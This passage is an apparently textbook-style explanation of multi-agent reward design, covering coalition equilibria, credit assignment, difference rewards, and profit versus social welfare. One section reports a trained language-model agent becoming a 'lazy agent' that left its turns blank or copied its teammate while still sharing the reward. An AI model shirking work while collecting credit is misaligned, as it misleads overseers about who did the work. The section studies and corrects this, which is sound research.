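### Letting groups of agents move together

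Since a joint move repairs the coverage example, an obvious remedy is to let agents coordinate in groups. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023), in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, study agents that share the reward G and can change their actions in groups of up to k. An allocation is a k-strong Nash equilibrium if no such group can raise G:

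$$G(a) \ge G(a'_\Gamma, a_{-\Gamma})$$

for every group Γ of at most k agents and every joint alternative a'_Γ. With k = 1 this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With k = n, only the best allocations qualify. When agents have conflicting rewards, there may be no k-strong equilibrium at all, but under a shared total there always is one, since no group of any size can improve on a best allocation.

For coverage problems there is a simple formula. Filmus and Ward analyse a search procedure that changes up to k choices at a time and stops when no such change helps. When each of n agents picks one option from its own list, the procedure stops at exactly the k-strong equilibria, and the worst of them achieves a share

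$$\frac{n-1}{2n-1-k}$$

of the best total. With 20 agents, the guarantee grows slowly at first:

| Largest group, k | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 1.00 |

*Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) plots the same 20-agent case by a different method, and its curve also runs from one half to 1. Pairs fully fix the two-agent example, but among 1,000 agents they barely raise the guarantee above one half.

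Filmus and Ward's worst case shows why small groups achieve so little. Suppose there are 20 agents, and up to five can switch together. One agent covers 19 sites worth 1 each. The other 19 agents cover worthless sites, though each could cover a different one of those 19. The first agent's only alternative is to cover 15 other sites. If it switches, G falls from 19 to 15, and the four agents that can switch with it add back at most 4, so no group of five can raise G. Six agents switching together could raise it to 20, and all 20 could raise it to the maximum of 19 + 15 = 34.

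For totals other than coverage, Ferguson and colleagues give a general test. Start from any allocation a, and let a random group of k agents switch to its part of some other allocation a'. Suppose the average result is always at least λG(a') − μG(a), for fixed non-negative numbers λ and μ. At a k-strong equilibrium, no group's switch gives more than G(a), so the average doesn't either. Putting the best allocation in place of a' gives G(a) ≥ λG(a*) − μG(a), and so

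$$\frac{G(a)}{G(a^*)} \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}.$$

When each resource's value depends only on how many agents use it, one can compute the exact guarantee by solving a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The programme's size grows with the cube of the number of agents.

Larger groups need more computation, because five agents with ten options each have 100,000 joint options to compare. Ferguson and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 25 agents choosing among bundles of 100 resources, in groups of one to five. Larger groups reached high totals much more regularly, though smaller groups reached modest totals with fewer evaluations of G.

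These guarantees apply once the agents reach an equilibrium, which can take a very long time. Paccagnan and colleagues point out that finding a Nash equilibrium in games of this kind is hard in the worst case. Ferguson and colleagues provide a weaker guarantee for the period before equilibrium. If randomly chosen groups of agents keep making their best reply, with group sizes drawn at suitable rates, the average total over a long run is at least about half the equilibrium guarantee.

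### Rewards that differ from G on purpose

Rewarding every agent with G can make the worst equilibrium worse than if each agent pursued its own interest. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) shows this for drivers on roads where delay rises linearly with traffic. Here the price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay, so higher is worse. The ratio is 2.5 when drivers minimise their own delay and 3 when every driver minimises everyone's total delay. The best reward rule that depends only on each road and the number of drivers on it lowers the ratio to about 2.012.

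The gap widens when delay can grow with the square of traffic. Chandan and colleagues calculate worst-case ratios of 9.58 for selfish drivers, 13 for drivers charged for the delay they cause others, and 5.101 for the best local rule. The charge gives the same equilibria as making each driver minimise total delay. In models where each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, it makes every equilibrium optimal, so the inefficiency comes from agents large enough to affect delay individually.

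All of this is consistent with the alignment argument. Drivers who minimise the total will stay at the best allocation if they start there, whereas selfish drivers may leave it. But drivers who minimise the total may also stay at a bad allocation out of consideration for others. For example, one of them might keep to a long detour because taking the direct road would slow the drivers already on it, even though those drivers have a good alternative and should move instead.

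Agent 2 does the same thing in the coverage example, staying on the worthless site because agent 1 already has A. The solution is to give it some reward for going to A anyway. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) examines rules that reward each agent on a site with a fraction f(j) of the site's value, where j is the number of agents there. Rewarding marginal contribution means f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for j > 1. Gairing had already found the rule whose worst equilibrium is best in 2009. When up to ten agents can share a site, that rule's values for f(1) to f(4) are 1, 0.418, 0.254 and 0.180.

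Under Gairing's rule, agent 2 receives nothing on C and would receive 0.418 on A, so it joins agent 1 on A. G does not change, but agent 1's reward falls from 1 to 0.418. Agent 1 would receive 1 on B, so it moves there, and G rises to 2. With many agents, the rule guarantees at least 1 − 1/e (about 0.632) of the best total at every equilibrium, compared with one half when the reward is G. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more for such problems, even with central control, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

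Under Gairing's rule, a best allocation may stop being an equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 can only cover A, worth 1, while agent 2 can cover A or a site D worth 0.3. The best total is 1.3, with agent 2 on D, and agent 2 stays there if it is rewarded with the shared total. Under Gairing's rule, it earns 0.3 on D and 0.418 for sharing A, so it leaves D, and the only equilibrium has a total of 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that any rule of this type that guarantees more than half of the best total at the worst equilibrium must have a price of stability below 1. A rule that guarantees 1 − 1/e at the worst equilibrium can guarantee no more than that at the best one.

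| | Reward is G or marginal contribution | Gairing's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst equilibrium | at least 0.5 | at least 0.632 |
| Best equilibrium | 1 | at least 0.632 |

Giving agents a little more information removes the trade-off. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the best site it could cover that no other agent has taken with the best uncovered site in a wider neighbourhood. This neighbourhood includes the options of any agent whose current site the first agent could take over, the options of any agent whose current site that second agent could take over, and so on. If the first agent's own option is at least as good, it follows its marginal contribution. Otherwise it follows Gairing's rule. In the first example, agent 2's only untaken option is the worthless C, while B is empty and within agent 1's reach, so agent 2 moves to A and pushes agent 1 out. In the second example,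 no empty site is better than D, so agent 2 stays there. Under this combined rule, every equilibrium still achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum, and some equilibrium is always optimal.

The designer can also keep a common reward but change the total it is based on. In Filmus and Ward's version, every agent tries to raise an auxiliary total that gives extra weight to sites covered more than once, since a site with two agents on it stays covered when one of them leaves. With many agents, the second agent at a site adds about 0.418 times as much as the first, the same fraction as in Gairing's rule. If the extra weight were so large that covering a site twice counted twice as much as covering it once, two agents on A would have no reason to separate. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization* (2024) extends the approach to every non-negative total that has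 diminishing returns and never falls when agents do more, and comes as close to 1 − 1/e as the user likes.

Chandan and colleagues tested designed rewards beyond hand-picked examples by generating 100,000 random value functions with diminishing returns, for up to ten agents. On average, the best designed rewards improved the guarantee by a factor of 1.144 over rewarding everyone with G. This factor compares worst cases, so it isn't evidence that agents will typically earn 14% more. A designer who can steer the agents to a good equilibrium may well prefer G.

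### One goal, different information

The one-half guarantee weakens when agents don't all know what the others are doing. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) cites a result that the guarantee falls to 1/3 when one agent is cut off from the rest, and that each additional isolated agent adds 1 to the denominator.

Agents may also have different information. Suppose the cluster is sometimes degraded, so that each unit earns c minus total use, where c is 12 on good days and 8 on bad days. Each service sees only its own status light, which is red or green with equal chance. The day is good if the two lights match and bad otherwise, so neither light alone gives any clue about c. If both services could see both lights, they would use 6 units in total on good days and 4 on bad days, for an average total profit of (36 + 16)/2 = 26. If they can't communicate, the best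 they can do is use 5 units in total every day, for an average of (35 + 15)/2 = 25. Both services maximise the same G and follow the best joint plan available without communication, but they still earn 1 less on average because neither can tell the other the colour of its light.

Finding the best joint plan is easy here but very hard in general. The usual model for agents that share one reward but have only local observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, which *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines formally. A plan must specify what each agent does after every sequence of observations it might see. With two possible observations per step, an agent could see 2,046 different sequences over ten steps. If it has two actions to choose from after each sequence, it has 2^2046 possible plans, a number with more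 than 600 digits.

A single agent faces the same number of plans, but it can compress its past into probabilities for the current state and plan from there. Two agents can't do this separately, because what agent 1 should do depends on what agent 2 has seen and will therefore do. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) study how hard it is to decide whether some plan reaches a given expected total within a limited number of steps. For one agent that sees the full state, a computer can decide this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows modestly with the size of the problem. For two agents with different observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, which provably rules out any polynomial-time method, and the worst case probably takes doubly exponential time. If there is no limit on the number of steps, no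 algorithm can answer the question in every case.

The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill a huge square grid so that all neighbours match. In the task, the environment secretly picks two squares and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile for its square. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same square, mismatched tiles for neighbouring squares, or the wrong tile for the top left corner. To be sure of never losing a point, they must agree in advance on a correct tiling of the whole grid. The description of the task can be short even when the puzzle is enormous. For a grid about a million squares wide, the environment needs only 80 steps to pick the two squares, one binary digit at a time, but the agents' plan has to cover about a trillion squares.

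*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) cites a proof that even a one-step problem is NP-hard for two agents when one has two options and the other has three. It also reports that the planning problem drops from NEXP-complete to NP-complete if each agent affects and observes only its own part of the system. If the agents also have one common goal state and every action reduces the reward by the same amount, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time.

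These are worst-case results about finding the best plan, so agents can still find a good one. Yang and Liu's 1,500 generators and dispatchers learned useful behaviour from local observations. But designers of large systems usually can't compute the best joint plan, so they often can't tell how far the learned behaviour falls short of it.

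## How an agent learns its own contribution from a shared total

An agent that learns from a shared total, G, has to work out how much of any change in G it caused. This credit assignment problem arises even when the reward is perfectly aligned with G, and it gets harder as the number of agents grows, because each agent's effect on G is mixed with the effects of all the others.

Suppose a city has 100,000 traffic lights, each with one right setting and one wrong one, and G is the number of lights on the right setting. If every light picks its setting at random each day, G has a standard deviation of about 158, while a single light changes G by only 1. A light that compared the average G on days when it used each setting would need about 400,000 days before the difference between the two averages was twice its standard error.

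### A limit on learning from the total alone

A better method would need fewer days, but only up to a point. Bagnell and Ng proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2005) that, in the worst case, any algorithm that learns only from the total needs a number of trials that grows almost in proportion to the number of agents.

The proof uses a simple learning problem with n agents, one state and one time step. Each agent has two actions, one of which gives a local reward of 1 and the other 0. In each trial, the algorithm picks an action for every agent and receives only the average of the n local rewards. It must end up within ε of the best possible average, where ε is below 0.05, so more than 95% of the agents must take the action that gives them 1.

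The proof works by counting. The average can take only n + 1 values, from 0/n to n/n. If the algorithm uses no randomness, its final choice depends only on the averages it has seen, so after m trials it can end up with at most (n + 1)^m different choices. Now suppose coin flips decide which action is right for each agent. Any particular list of actions will be right for about half of the agents, and the chance that it is right for 90% or more is at most e^(−0.32n). The chance that even one of the algorithm's possible final choices does this well is therefore at most

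$$(n+1)^m\, e^{-0.32n}.$$

When m is small, this is below 1/4, so the algorithm fails for more than three-quarters of the ways the coins could land. To avoid that, it needs at least

$$m \ge \frac{0.32n + \log(1/4)}{\log(n+1)}$$

trials, where the logarithms are natural. Bagnell and Ng extend the result to algorithms that use randomness by looking at their average performance.

For 100,000 traffic lights, the formula gives about 2,800 days, or more than seven years. Bagnell and Ng give the figure as "on the order of 100,000 days", leaving out the constant and the logarithm. The formula gives only a lower limit, so the larger figure could be more accurate for some algorithms. In this simple problem, a central controller could finish in 100,001 days by recording G on the first day, then changing one light per day and keeping each change that raised G.

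A simulator can simulate that many days quickly, so the limit matters most for agents that learn from real experience. It also applies only to algorithms that get no information except the total. Yang and Liu's 1,500 agents, for example, also received a signal from an engineering model.

If the algorithm can see every agent's local reward, one trial is enough to solve the same problem, because any agent that receives 0 should switch. Bagnell and Ng show that in more realistic problems, which have noise, several time steps and agents that affect their neighbours, the number of trials need only grow with the logarithm of the number of agents. Ten times as many agents means ten times as many estimates that could go wrong, but the chance of a badly wrong estimate falls exponentially with the number of trials, so a fixed number of extra trials is enough to compensate.

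This result depends on strong assumptions. The algorithm must know which agents affect which, no agent can have more than a fixed number of neighbours, and the trials must cover every local situation often enough. The algorithm uses the local rewards as data to build a model of the whole system, then searches for the joint policy with the highest total in that model, rather than training each agent to raise its own local reward. The objective is still G, though the search can take an enormous amount of computation.

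### Rewarding an agent with the difference it makes

There is another way to get a clearer signal, which is to subtract from G the part that the agent had nothing to do with. Choose a default action c_i for agent i, such as doing nothing. The difference reward is

$$D_i(a) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

the actual total minus what the total would have been if agent i had taken its default action and the others had done the same as before. If agent i compares two actions, the second term is the same for both, so it cancels:

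$$D_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - D_i(a_i', a_{-i}) = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

Any change in the agent's action therefore changes D_i by exactly as much as it changes G, so the reward is aligned with G. Wolpert and Tumer call this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like if he had never been born.

On the shared cluster, suppose both services use 3 units, so G is 36. Without service 1, service 2 would earn 3 × 9 = 27. Service 1's difference reward is therefore 36 − 27 = 9. Its own profit is 18, but its load lowers service 2's profit from 27 to 18, and 18 − 9 is also 9. In general,

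$$D_1 = x_1(12 - x_1 - x_2) - x_1 x_2,$$

which is service 1's own profit minus the cost it imposes on service 2. As in the Groves scheme, the correction makes the agent's reward reflect its effect on others.

The difference reward is useful because it usually responds less than G does to what the other agents do. Suppose ten services use 1 unit each, so the cluster is crowded and G is 20. If service 1 gives up its unit, G rises by 7, and so does service 1's difference reward. If another service gives up its unit instead, G again rises by 7, but service 1's difference reward rises by only 2. With G as its reward, service 1 can't tell the two cases apart.

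Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert, in *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, measure this property with a ratio that they call learnability:

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_{a_i} R_i \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{a_{-i}} R_i \rVert}.$$

The ratio's numerator is how fast agent i's reward changes as its own action changes, and the denominator is how fast that reward changes as the other agents' actions change. A high ratio means that most of the variation in the reward comes from the agent itself.

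On the cluster, with total use X, a small change in service 1's own use changes both G and the difference reward D_1 at the rate 12 − 2X. A small change in another service's use changes G at the same rate, but changes D_1 at the rate −2x_1. The difference reward therefore has a higher ratio than G whenever total use differs from 6 by more than x_1. With ten services using 1 unit each, total use is 10, which is 4 units too high, so the difference reward's ratio is four times G's.

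When two services use 3 units each, the difference reward does worse than G, which is at its peak and hardly responds to small changes. If service 2 moves from 3 units to 4, G falls only from 36 to 35, but service 1's difference reward falls from 9 to 3, even though service 1 still uses 3 units. Changing the default action from 0 units to 3 solves this problem, because service 1's difference reward is then always 0 when it uses 3 units, whatever service 2 does. Tumer and colleagues report that a default close to the agent's average action usually works better than removing the agent.

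The aristocrat utility takes this idea further by comparing the agent's action with the average over all its possible actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them:

$$A_i(a) = G(a) - \sum_{a_i'} p_i(a_i')\, G(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

Suppose service 1 uses 3 units half the time and 5 units the other half, while service 2 always uses 3. G is then 36 or 32, with an average of 34, so service 1 receives +2 when it uses 3 units and −2 when it uses 5. Under certain approximations, this version has the highest learnability of any difference reward. However, the probabilities p_i change as the agent learns, so the reward changes too. Long tasks also have too many alternatives to average over. An agent that chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has about a million possible sequences.

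All of these rewards require calculating G for a situation that didn't happen. This is easy on the cluster, because each service can work out the total load from its earnings per unit and calculate the rest if it knows the formula for G. It is harder when an action's effects spread over time. For such cases, Wolpert and Tumer take the record of what happened, set everything the action could have affected to zero, and calculate G for the edited record. This avoids simulating how the system would have developed without the action, and the edited record may even describe something physically impossible. The reward is still aligned, because the edited record doesn't depend on what the agent did. If the designer overlooks some of the action's effects, the alignment is only approximate. Wolpert and Tumer sometimes leave out weak effects on purpose, because they expect the clearer signal to outweigh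 the small loss of alignment.

### Early tests with rovers, sensors and aircraft

Researchers tested difference rewards in simulations in the early 2000s, using much simpler learning programs than today's. In Tumer and colleagues' experiment, rovers move around a grid and collect tokens of different values. Each token disappears when a rover picks it up, and G is the total value the rovers collect.

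A small example with two rovers, each with two moves, shows how the rewards differ. Rover 1 can reach a token worth 10 in two moves. Rover 2 can reach the same token in one move, or a token worth 5 in two moves.

| Rover 2 takes | G | Rover 2's own reward | Rover 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| the token worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| the token worth 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

If rover 2 takes the more valuable token, its difference reward is 0 because rover 1 would have collected that token anyway. A rover rewarded only for what it collects will learn to take the token, which lowers the total by 5.

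The main experiment had 10 rovers on a grid of 100 squares. Rovers that learned from their own collections did worse than rovers that moved at random, because they all went after the most valuable tokens. Rovers that learned from the shared total did better but improved slowly. Rovers that learned from either version of the difference reward performed almost optimally. The ranking was similar with 100 rovers on 1,024 squares, but the shared total worked even less well. With only a few rovers, those that learned from their own collections did acceptably well because they seldom got in each other's way.

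The aristocrat utility was no better than the simpler difference reward in this experiment, where Tumer and colleagues had to approximate it. It did much better in Tumer and Wolpert's *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. The task there is to choose a subset of faulty measuring devices whose errors cancel out as nearly as possible, and one agent per device decides whether to include it. With 100 devices, agents that learned from the shared total did poorly, while agents with the aristocrat utility did best. With 1,000 devices, the aristocrat agents beat a simple search method by a factor of up to twenty. Only they benefited properly from the larger choice of devices, as agents with the simpler difference reward gained no more from it than random choice did.

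*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) applied personalised rewards to a more realistic problem. Each agent is responsible for one location in the airspace and sets how far apart aircraft must stay as they pass through it. In simulations, the personalised rewards reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with a global reward, and by up to 67% compared with a method the industry used at the time. The typical gain may have been smaller.

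Wolpert and Tumer's own tests on data networks are weaker evidence about credit assignment. They found that costs per packet were up to 32% higher when routers sent traffic along the shortest path than when they learned from difference rewards. But shortest-path routers ignore the delays they cause to other traffic, so this comparison mainly shows the value of being aligned with G, not how much a difference reward gains over a shared total.

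### Lazy agents in teams of language models

When agents are rewarded with a shared total, an agent that contributes nothing still receives the reward for its teammates' work, and training reinforces whatever it happened to be doing. Researchers call this a lazy agent, although the agent has no wish to avoid work.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a two-member team that solves mathematics problems. Both agents are the same language model with different instructions. One plans and checks progress, and the other does the calculations and proofs. They take turns, and at the end the training system rewards every turn according to whether the final answer is right.

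To see how much a turn mattered, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's access to it and measured how much the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero. It often left its turn blank or repeated what the planner had written, so the planner did nearly all the reasoning. On a standard set of 500 problems, the trained team scored 74.4%, slightly below the 75.0% it had scored before training. An instruction not to give trivial answers raised the score only to 75.6%.

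The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

| | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no extra training | 50.24 | 55.41 |
| Two roles, trained on one outcome reward | 51.97 | 57.24 |
| Single agent, trained on the outcome | 55.08 | 58.05 |
| Two roles, with Zhang and colleagues' changes | 58.43 | 62.49 |

With the plain outcome reward, the team did worse than one agent working alone, but with the changes it did better. One of the seven benchmarks has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes that score by more than 3 points. The models date from 2024.

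The training formula was another cause, alongside the shared reward. It divided the update from each attempt by the number of turns, to avoid favouring long conversations. If one attempt reached the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn got a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/6 in the second. Attempts with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, especially early in training, so the formula favoured them.

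Zhang and colleagues removed this division and added a reward for influential turns. They estimated a turn's influence by deleting it and measuring how much the probability of the next turn changed, then averaging over similar turns in other attempts. They also trained the calculating agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that helped. On four of the benchmarks, the complete method averaged 50.0 with the smaller model. Restoring the division by turns lowered the average to 45.0. Removing the influence reward lowered it to 43.6, so correcting the formula was not enough to achieve the full result.

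An influence reward is not a difference reward, because a misleading turn can strongly influence the next one and make the final answer worse. The influence reward therefore provides a signal about each turn but is less aligned with the outcome. To calculate a difference reward, the system would have to replace a turn with a default and rerun the rest of the conversation, perhaps many times. Zhang and colleagues think that kind of resampling would require too much computation during training.

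Larger teams make the problem harder. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, argues informally that if a system spreads one final reward evenly over every decision, the signal for each decision gets harder to detect as the number of decisions grows. The developer Moonshot has reported training a model that coordinates up to 100 others over as many as 1,500 steps. Only two of the 84 works in the survey's collection provide a signal for individual messages, and only one of those estimates what would have happened without the message.

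The survey also points out that when the coordinating model creates another agent, the record of that run doesn't show what would have happened from the same point if it hadn't. Comparing average results with and without the extra agent could be misleading, since the model may create more agents for harder tasks. The training system has to try both options from similar starting points or make assumptions about the one it didn't try.

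### Drone fleets and two meanings of "individual reward"

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compares shared and individual rewards for simulated drones that carry out tasks such as inspecting wind turbines. The drones must finish every task and return to base before their batteries run out. The simulations ranged from a grid of 5 × 5 points with 10 drones to one of 8 × 8 points with 26.

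On the smallest grid, success rates were similar with both kinds of reward, but drones with individual rewards finished in fewer steps. On larger grids, the success rate with the shared reward fell sharply, and missions took close to the maximum number of steps. With individual rewards, the success rate stayed near 100%. Li and Li attribute the gap to credit assignment. Because they increased the grid size and the number of drones together, it is unclear how much of the decline came from having more agents.

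In the simulator, the drones act one after another within each time step, and each drone's reward is the amount by which its action reduces the work remaining on all the tasks. This is almost a difference reward whose default action is to do no work. A drone earns nothing for arriving at a task that another drone has already finished. The result is therefore not evidence for rewarding each drone with its own results.

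The reward also has a battery term, based on the drone's own remaining charge when the mission succeeds. This term is less well aligned with the fleet's goal, because a drone can save its own charge by leaving work to others, even if they have to fly further to do it. The reward for progress counters this incentive, and the balance between the two depends on how heavily the designer weights the battery term.

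### When a clearer signal costs alignment

The claim that individual rewards scale better is therefore well supported for rewards that measure each agent's contribution to G. For rewards based on an agent's own results, whether the claim holds depends on how much the agents affect each other. In Bagnell and Ng's simplest problem, no agent's action affects another agent's reward, so each agent's own reward is easy to learn from and perfectly aligned with G. On the cluster, each service's own profit is also easy to learn from, but it leads the eleven services to a total profit of 11 when 36 is available, and more training would only bring the total closer to 11.

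Many real problems lie in between. Bagnell and Ng also simulated a ring of computers in which a failure makes neighbouring machines more likely to fail, and each agent decides when to reboot its machine. Agents that learned from rewards in their own neighbourhood needed about the same number of trials whatever the size of the network, up to more than 100 machines. With the global reward, the number of trials grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network. The local learners did well, but they are not guaranteed to reach the best joint policy, because a machine's failure can affect machines beyond its immediate neighbours.

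The cluster example shows roughly how much an imperfect correction is worth. Suppose each service's reward is its own profit minus some fraction of the cost it imposes on the others. A fraction of 0 gives the own-profit reward, and a fraction of 1 gives the difference reward. When the services settle at equal use, total profit is as follows.

| Fraction of the cost counted | Two services | Eleven services |
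|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 32.9 |
| 1 | 36 | 36 |

Counting half of the cost recovers more than four-fifths of the loss with two services, and almost nine-tenths with eleven. A designer who can only estimate the agents' effects on each other may therefore do much better with a rough difference reward than by rewarding each agent with its own profit. The rough reward may also do better than an exact shared total if that total is too noisy to learn from in the time available. The total in this example is smooth and has a single peak, so an equally rough correction could lose more profit in other problems.

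Even an exact difference reward has the same equilibria as a shared total, including the bad ones. It also depends entirely on the designer's choice of G. Write D_i^G for agent i's difference reward calculated from G, and D_i^W for the reward it would receive if the designer could calculate W instead. Then

$$D_i^G = D_i^W + D_i^{\,G-W}.$$

The last term is the agent's contribution to the gap between G and W. The subtraction removes what other agents did but keeps this term, so the agent gets full credit for widening the gap.

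Suppose each unit in use on the cluster also does harm worth 2 to people outside the system, so that W = G − 2X. Service 2 uses 3 units, and service 1 is deciding between 2 and 3. If service 1 uses 3, G rises from 35 to 36 and its difference reward from 8 to 9, but W falls from 25 to 24. With a noisy shared total, service 1 might take a long time to detect a gain of 1, or miss it. A good difference reward lets it find that gain sooner and more reliably, which lowers W.

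## When total profit and social welfare differ

Total profit counts only what sellers earn, so whether it is a good guide to welfare depends on how buyers and people outside the trade fare. Economists can use standard measures of what buyers and sellers gain to work out when a rise in profit is also a rise in welfare.

### Consumer, producer and total surplus

A buyer's surplus is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. Someone who would pay up to 9 for an hour of computing and gets it for 4 gains 5. Consumer surplus is the sum of these gains over all buyers. Producer surplus is what the sellers receive minus what it cost them to supply the units they sold, which is the same as profit if there are no fixed costs. Total surplus is the two added together:

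$$\sum (\text{value} - \text{price}) + \sum (\text{price} - \text{cost}) = \sum (\text{value} - \text{cost}).$$

The price cancels out, as the households' bills did in the electricity market that Song and colleagues simulated. A sale creates surplus whenever the buyer values the unit at more than it cost to supply, and the price only determines how that surplus is divided. Total surplus is still only a candidate for W, because it weights a dollar equally whoever receives it.

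Suppose a hosting company sells into a large market where the price is 4, and is too small to move that price. If an extra unit costs 3 to supply, selling it raises profit by 1. When the market clears, meaning that buyers want exactly as much as sellers offer, the last buyer values a unit at about 4, so that buyer roughly breaks even and total surplus also rises by 1. If the unit cost 5, profit and total surplus would both fall by 1. Changes in the company's profit therefore match changes in total surplus.

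The match between profit and welfare fails if the company can move the price, because some of its profit may then come at its customers' expense. It also fails if supplying the unit harms an outsider, since the cost of 3 doesn't include that harm. Finally, it fails if buyers misjudge what they are getting. Suppose someone pays 6 for a service that costs 3 to supply, believing it is worth 10 to them when it is really worth 2. Profit rises by 3, the buyer loses 4, and total surplus falls by 1.

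Even with a fixed price, total profit and social welfare can differ if the market doesn't clear. Suppose a city sets the fare for a taxi trip at 10, the trip would cost the operator 11, and the passenger would pay up to 25. Agents rewarded with the fleet's total profit turn the trip down because it would lose 1, although it would create a surplus of 14. But if the agents must meet all demand, as Yang and Liu's electricity generators must, any cut in costs raises total surplus by the same amount, because customers still get the same electricity.

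### The case for profit as a goal

The strongest theoretical support for profit comes from the first welfare theorem, which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved in its modern form in 1951. Its assumptions are that every firm maximises its own profit, every household buys what it likes best within its budget, none of them can influence market prices, and people affect one another only through what they buy and sell. Under these conditions the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no feasible alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

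The proof starts from an alternative that makes one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's goods in the alternative must cost more than their income, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's goods must cost at least as much as their income, provided people always want a little more of something. The goods in the alternative are therefore worth more, at market prices, than everyone's combined income. That income is the value of what people own plus the firms' profits, so the firms would have to make a larger total profit at those prices. But they are already making the largest profit they can, so no such alternative exists.

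Rewarding each firm in this setting with all the firms' profits would make no difference as long as they all kept treating prices as given, because the sum is largest when every firm's profit is largest. However, agents with a shared total have no reason to treat prices as given. One small seller barely gains by holding back output to push up the price, but the higher price benefits all the sellers, and a shared reward includes the whole benefit. A shared reward can therefore undo price-taking, the condition that made total profit a good objective.

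The theorem is also consistent with extreme inequality. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient.

In a 1970 essay for *The New York Times Magazine*, Milton Friedman based his case for profit on who has the right to decide how a company's money is spent. He argued that executives work for the owners, so an executive who spends the company's money on a social cause is spending other people's money without their consent. Owners who care about the cause can give to it themselves. Friedman also required the company to stay within the law and compete openly, without deception or fraud. A price-fixing agreement fails that condition, so his argument doesn't defend it.

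Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They agree that a company should serve its owners but deny that owners want only money. Friedman's division of labour works if the owners' donations can do as much good as the company could by behaving differently, but often they can't. Suppose a company makes an extra 100 by dumping waste in a river, and cleaning the river costs 300. Owners who care about the river would prefer that the company not dump the waste, because the extra 100 would pay for only a third of the cleaning. One of Hart and Zingales's examples is a retailer that sells high-capacity ammunition magazines. Owners who worry about mass shootings may do more good by stopping the sales than by giving the profits to a gun control campaign. Hart and Zingales would let shareholders vote on such policies.

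Their reply is convincing, but the welfare of a company's owners is still not W. If the owners don't care about the river, a vote won't protect it. Friedman's condition is also harder to satisfy with learning programs than with executives, who know the law and can go to prison for breaking it. A program that learns only from profit will follow rules of fair dealing only if the designer builds them into its reward or its available actions, or if breaking them reduces that profit.

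### The two services as sellers

On the shared cluster, each unit in use earned 12 minus total use, because load slowed everything down. The same numbers can describe a market in which two firms sell the same service at no running cost. Each customer wants one small unit, and the maximum prices they would pay are spread evenly from 12 down to 0. To sell X units in total, the firms have to accept a price of 12 − X, so their profits are the same as before. Economists call this Cournot competition, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who analysed such a market in 1838.

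The rewards are unchanged, so the agents behave as before. They settle at 4 units each when rewarded with their own profit, and at 6 units between them when rewarded with the total profit. But we can now calculate what customers gain. At a price of 12 − X, the customer willing to pay the most gains X and the last buyer gains nothing. The average gain is X/2 on each of X units, so consumer surplus is X²/2.

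| Total output | Price | Total profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (shared total) | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| 8 (own profit) | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

Rewarding each firm with total profit instead of its own raises total profit from 32 to 36, but cuts consumer surplus from 32 to 18 and total surplus from 64 to 54. Customers still buy six of the units but pay 2 more for each, which transfers 12 to the firms. The other two units, which were worth between 4 and 6 to their buyers, go unsold, so their combined value of 10 is lost to both customers and firms.

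In the congestion version, rewarding both firms with total profit was an improvement, at least for anyone who cared only about the two services' profits. In a market, that conclusion reverses. When firm 1 expands on a congested cluster, firm 2's units earn less because they run more slowly, and nobody gains what firm 2 loses. When firm 1 expands in a market, firm 2's units earn less because customers pay less for them, so the customers gain exactly what firm 2 loses. Total profit includes firm 2's loss in both cases but leaves out the customers' gain, so it also leaves out the harm to customers when the firms cut back together.

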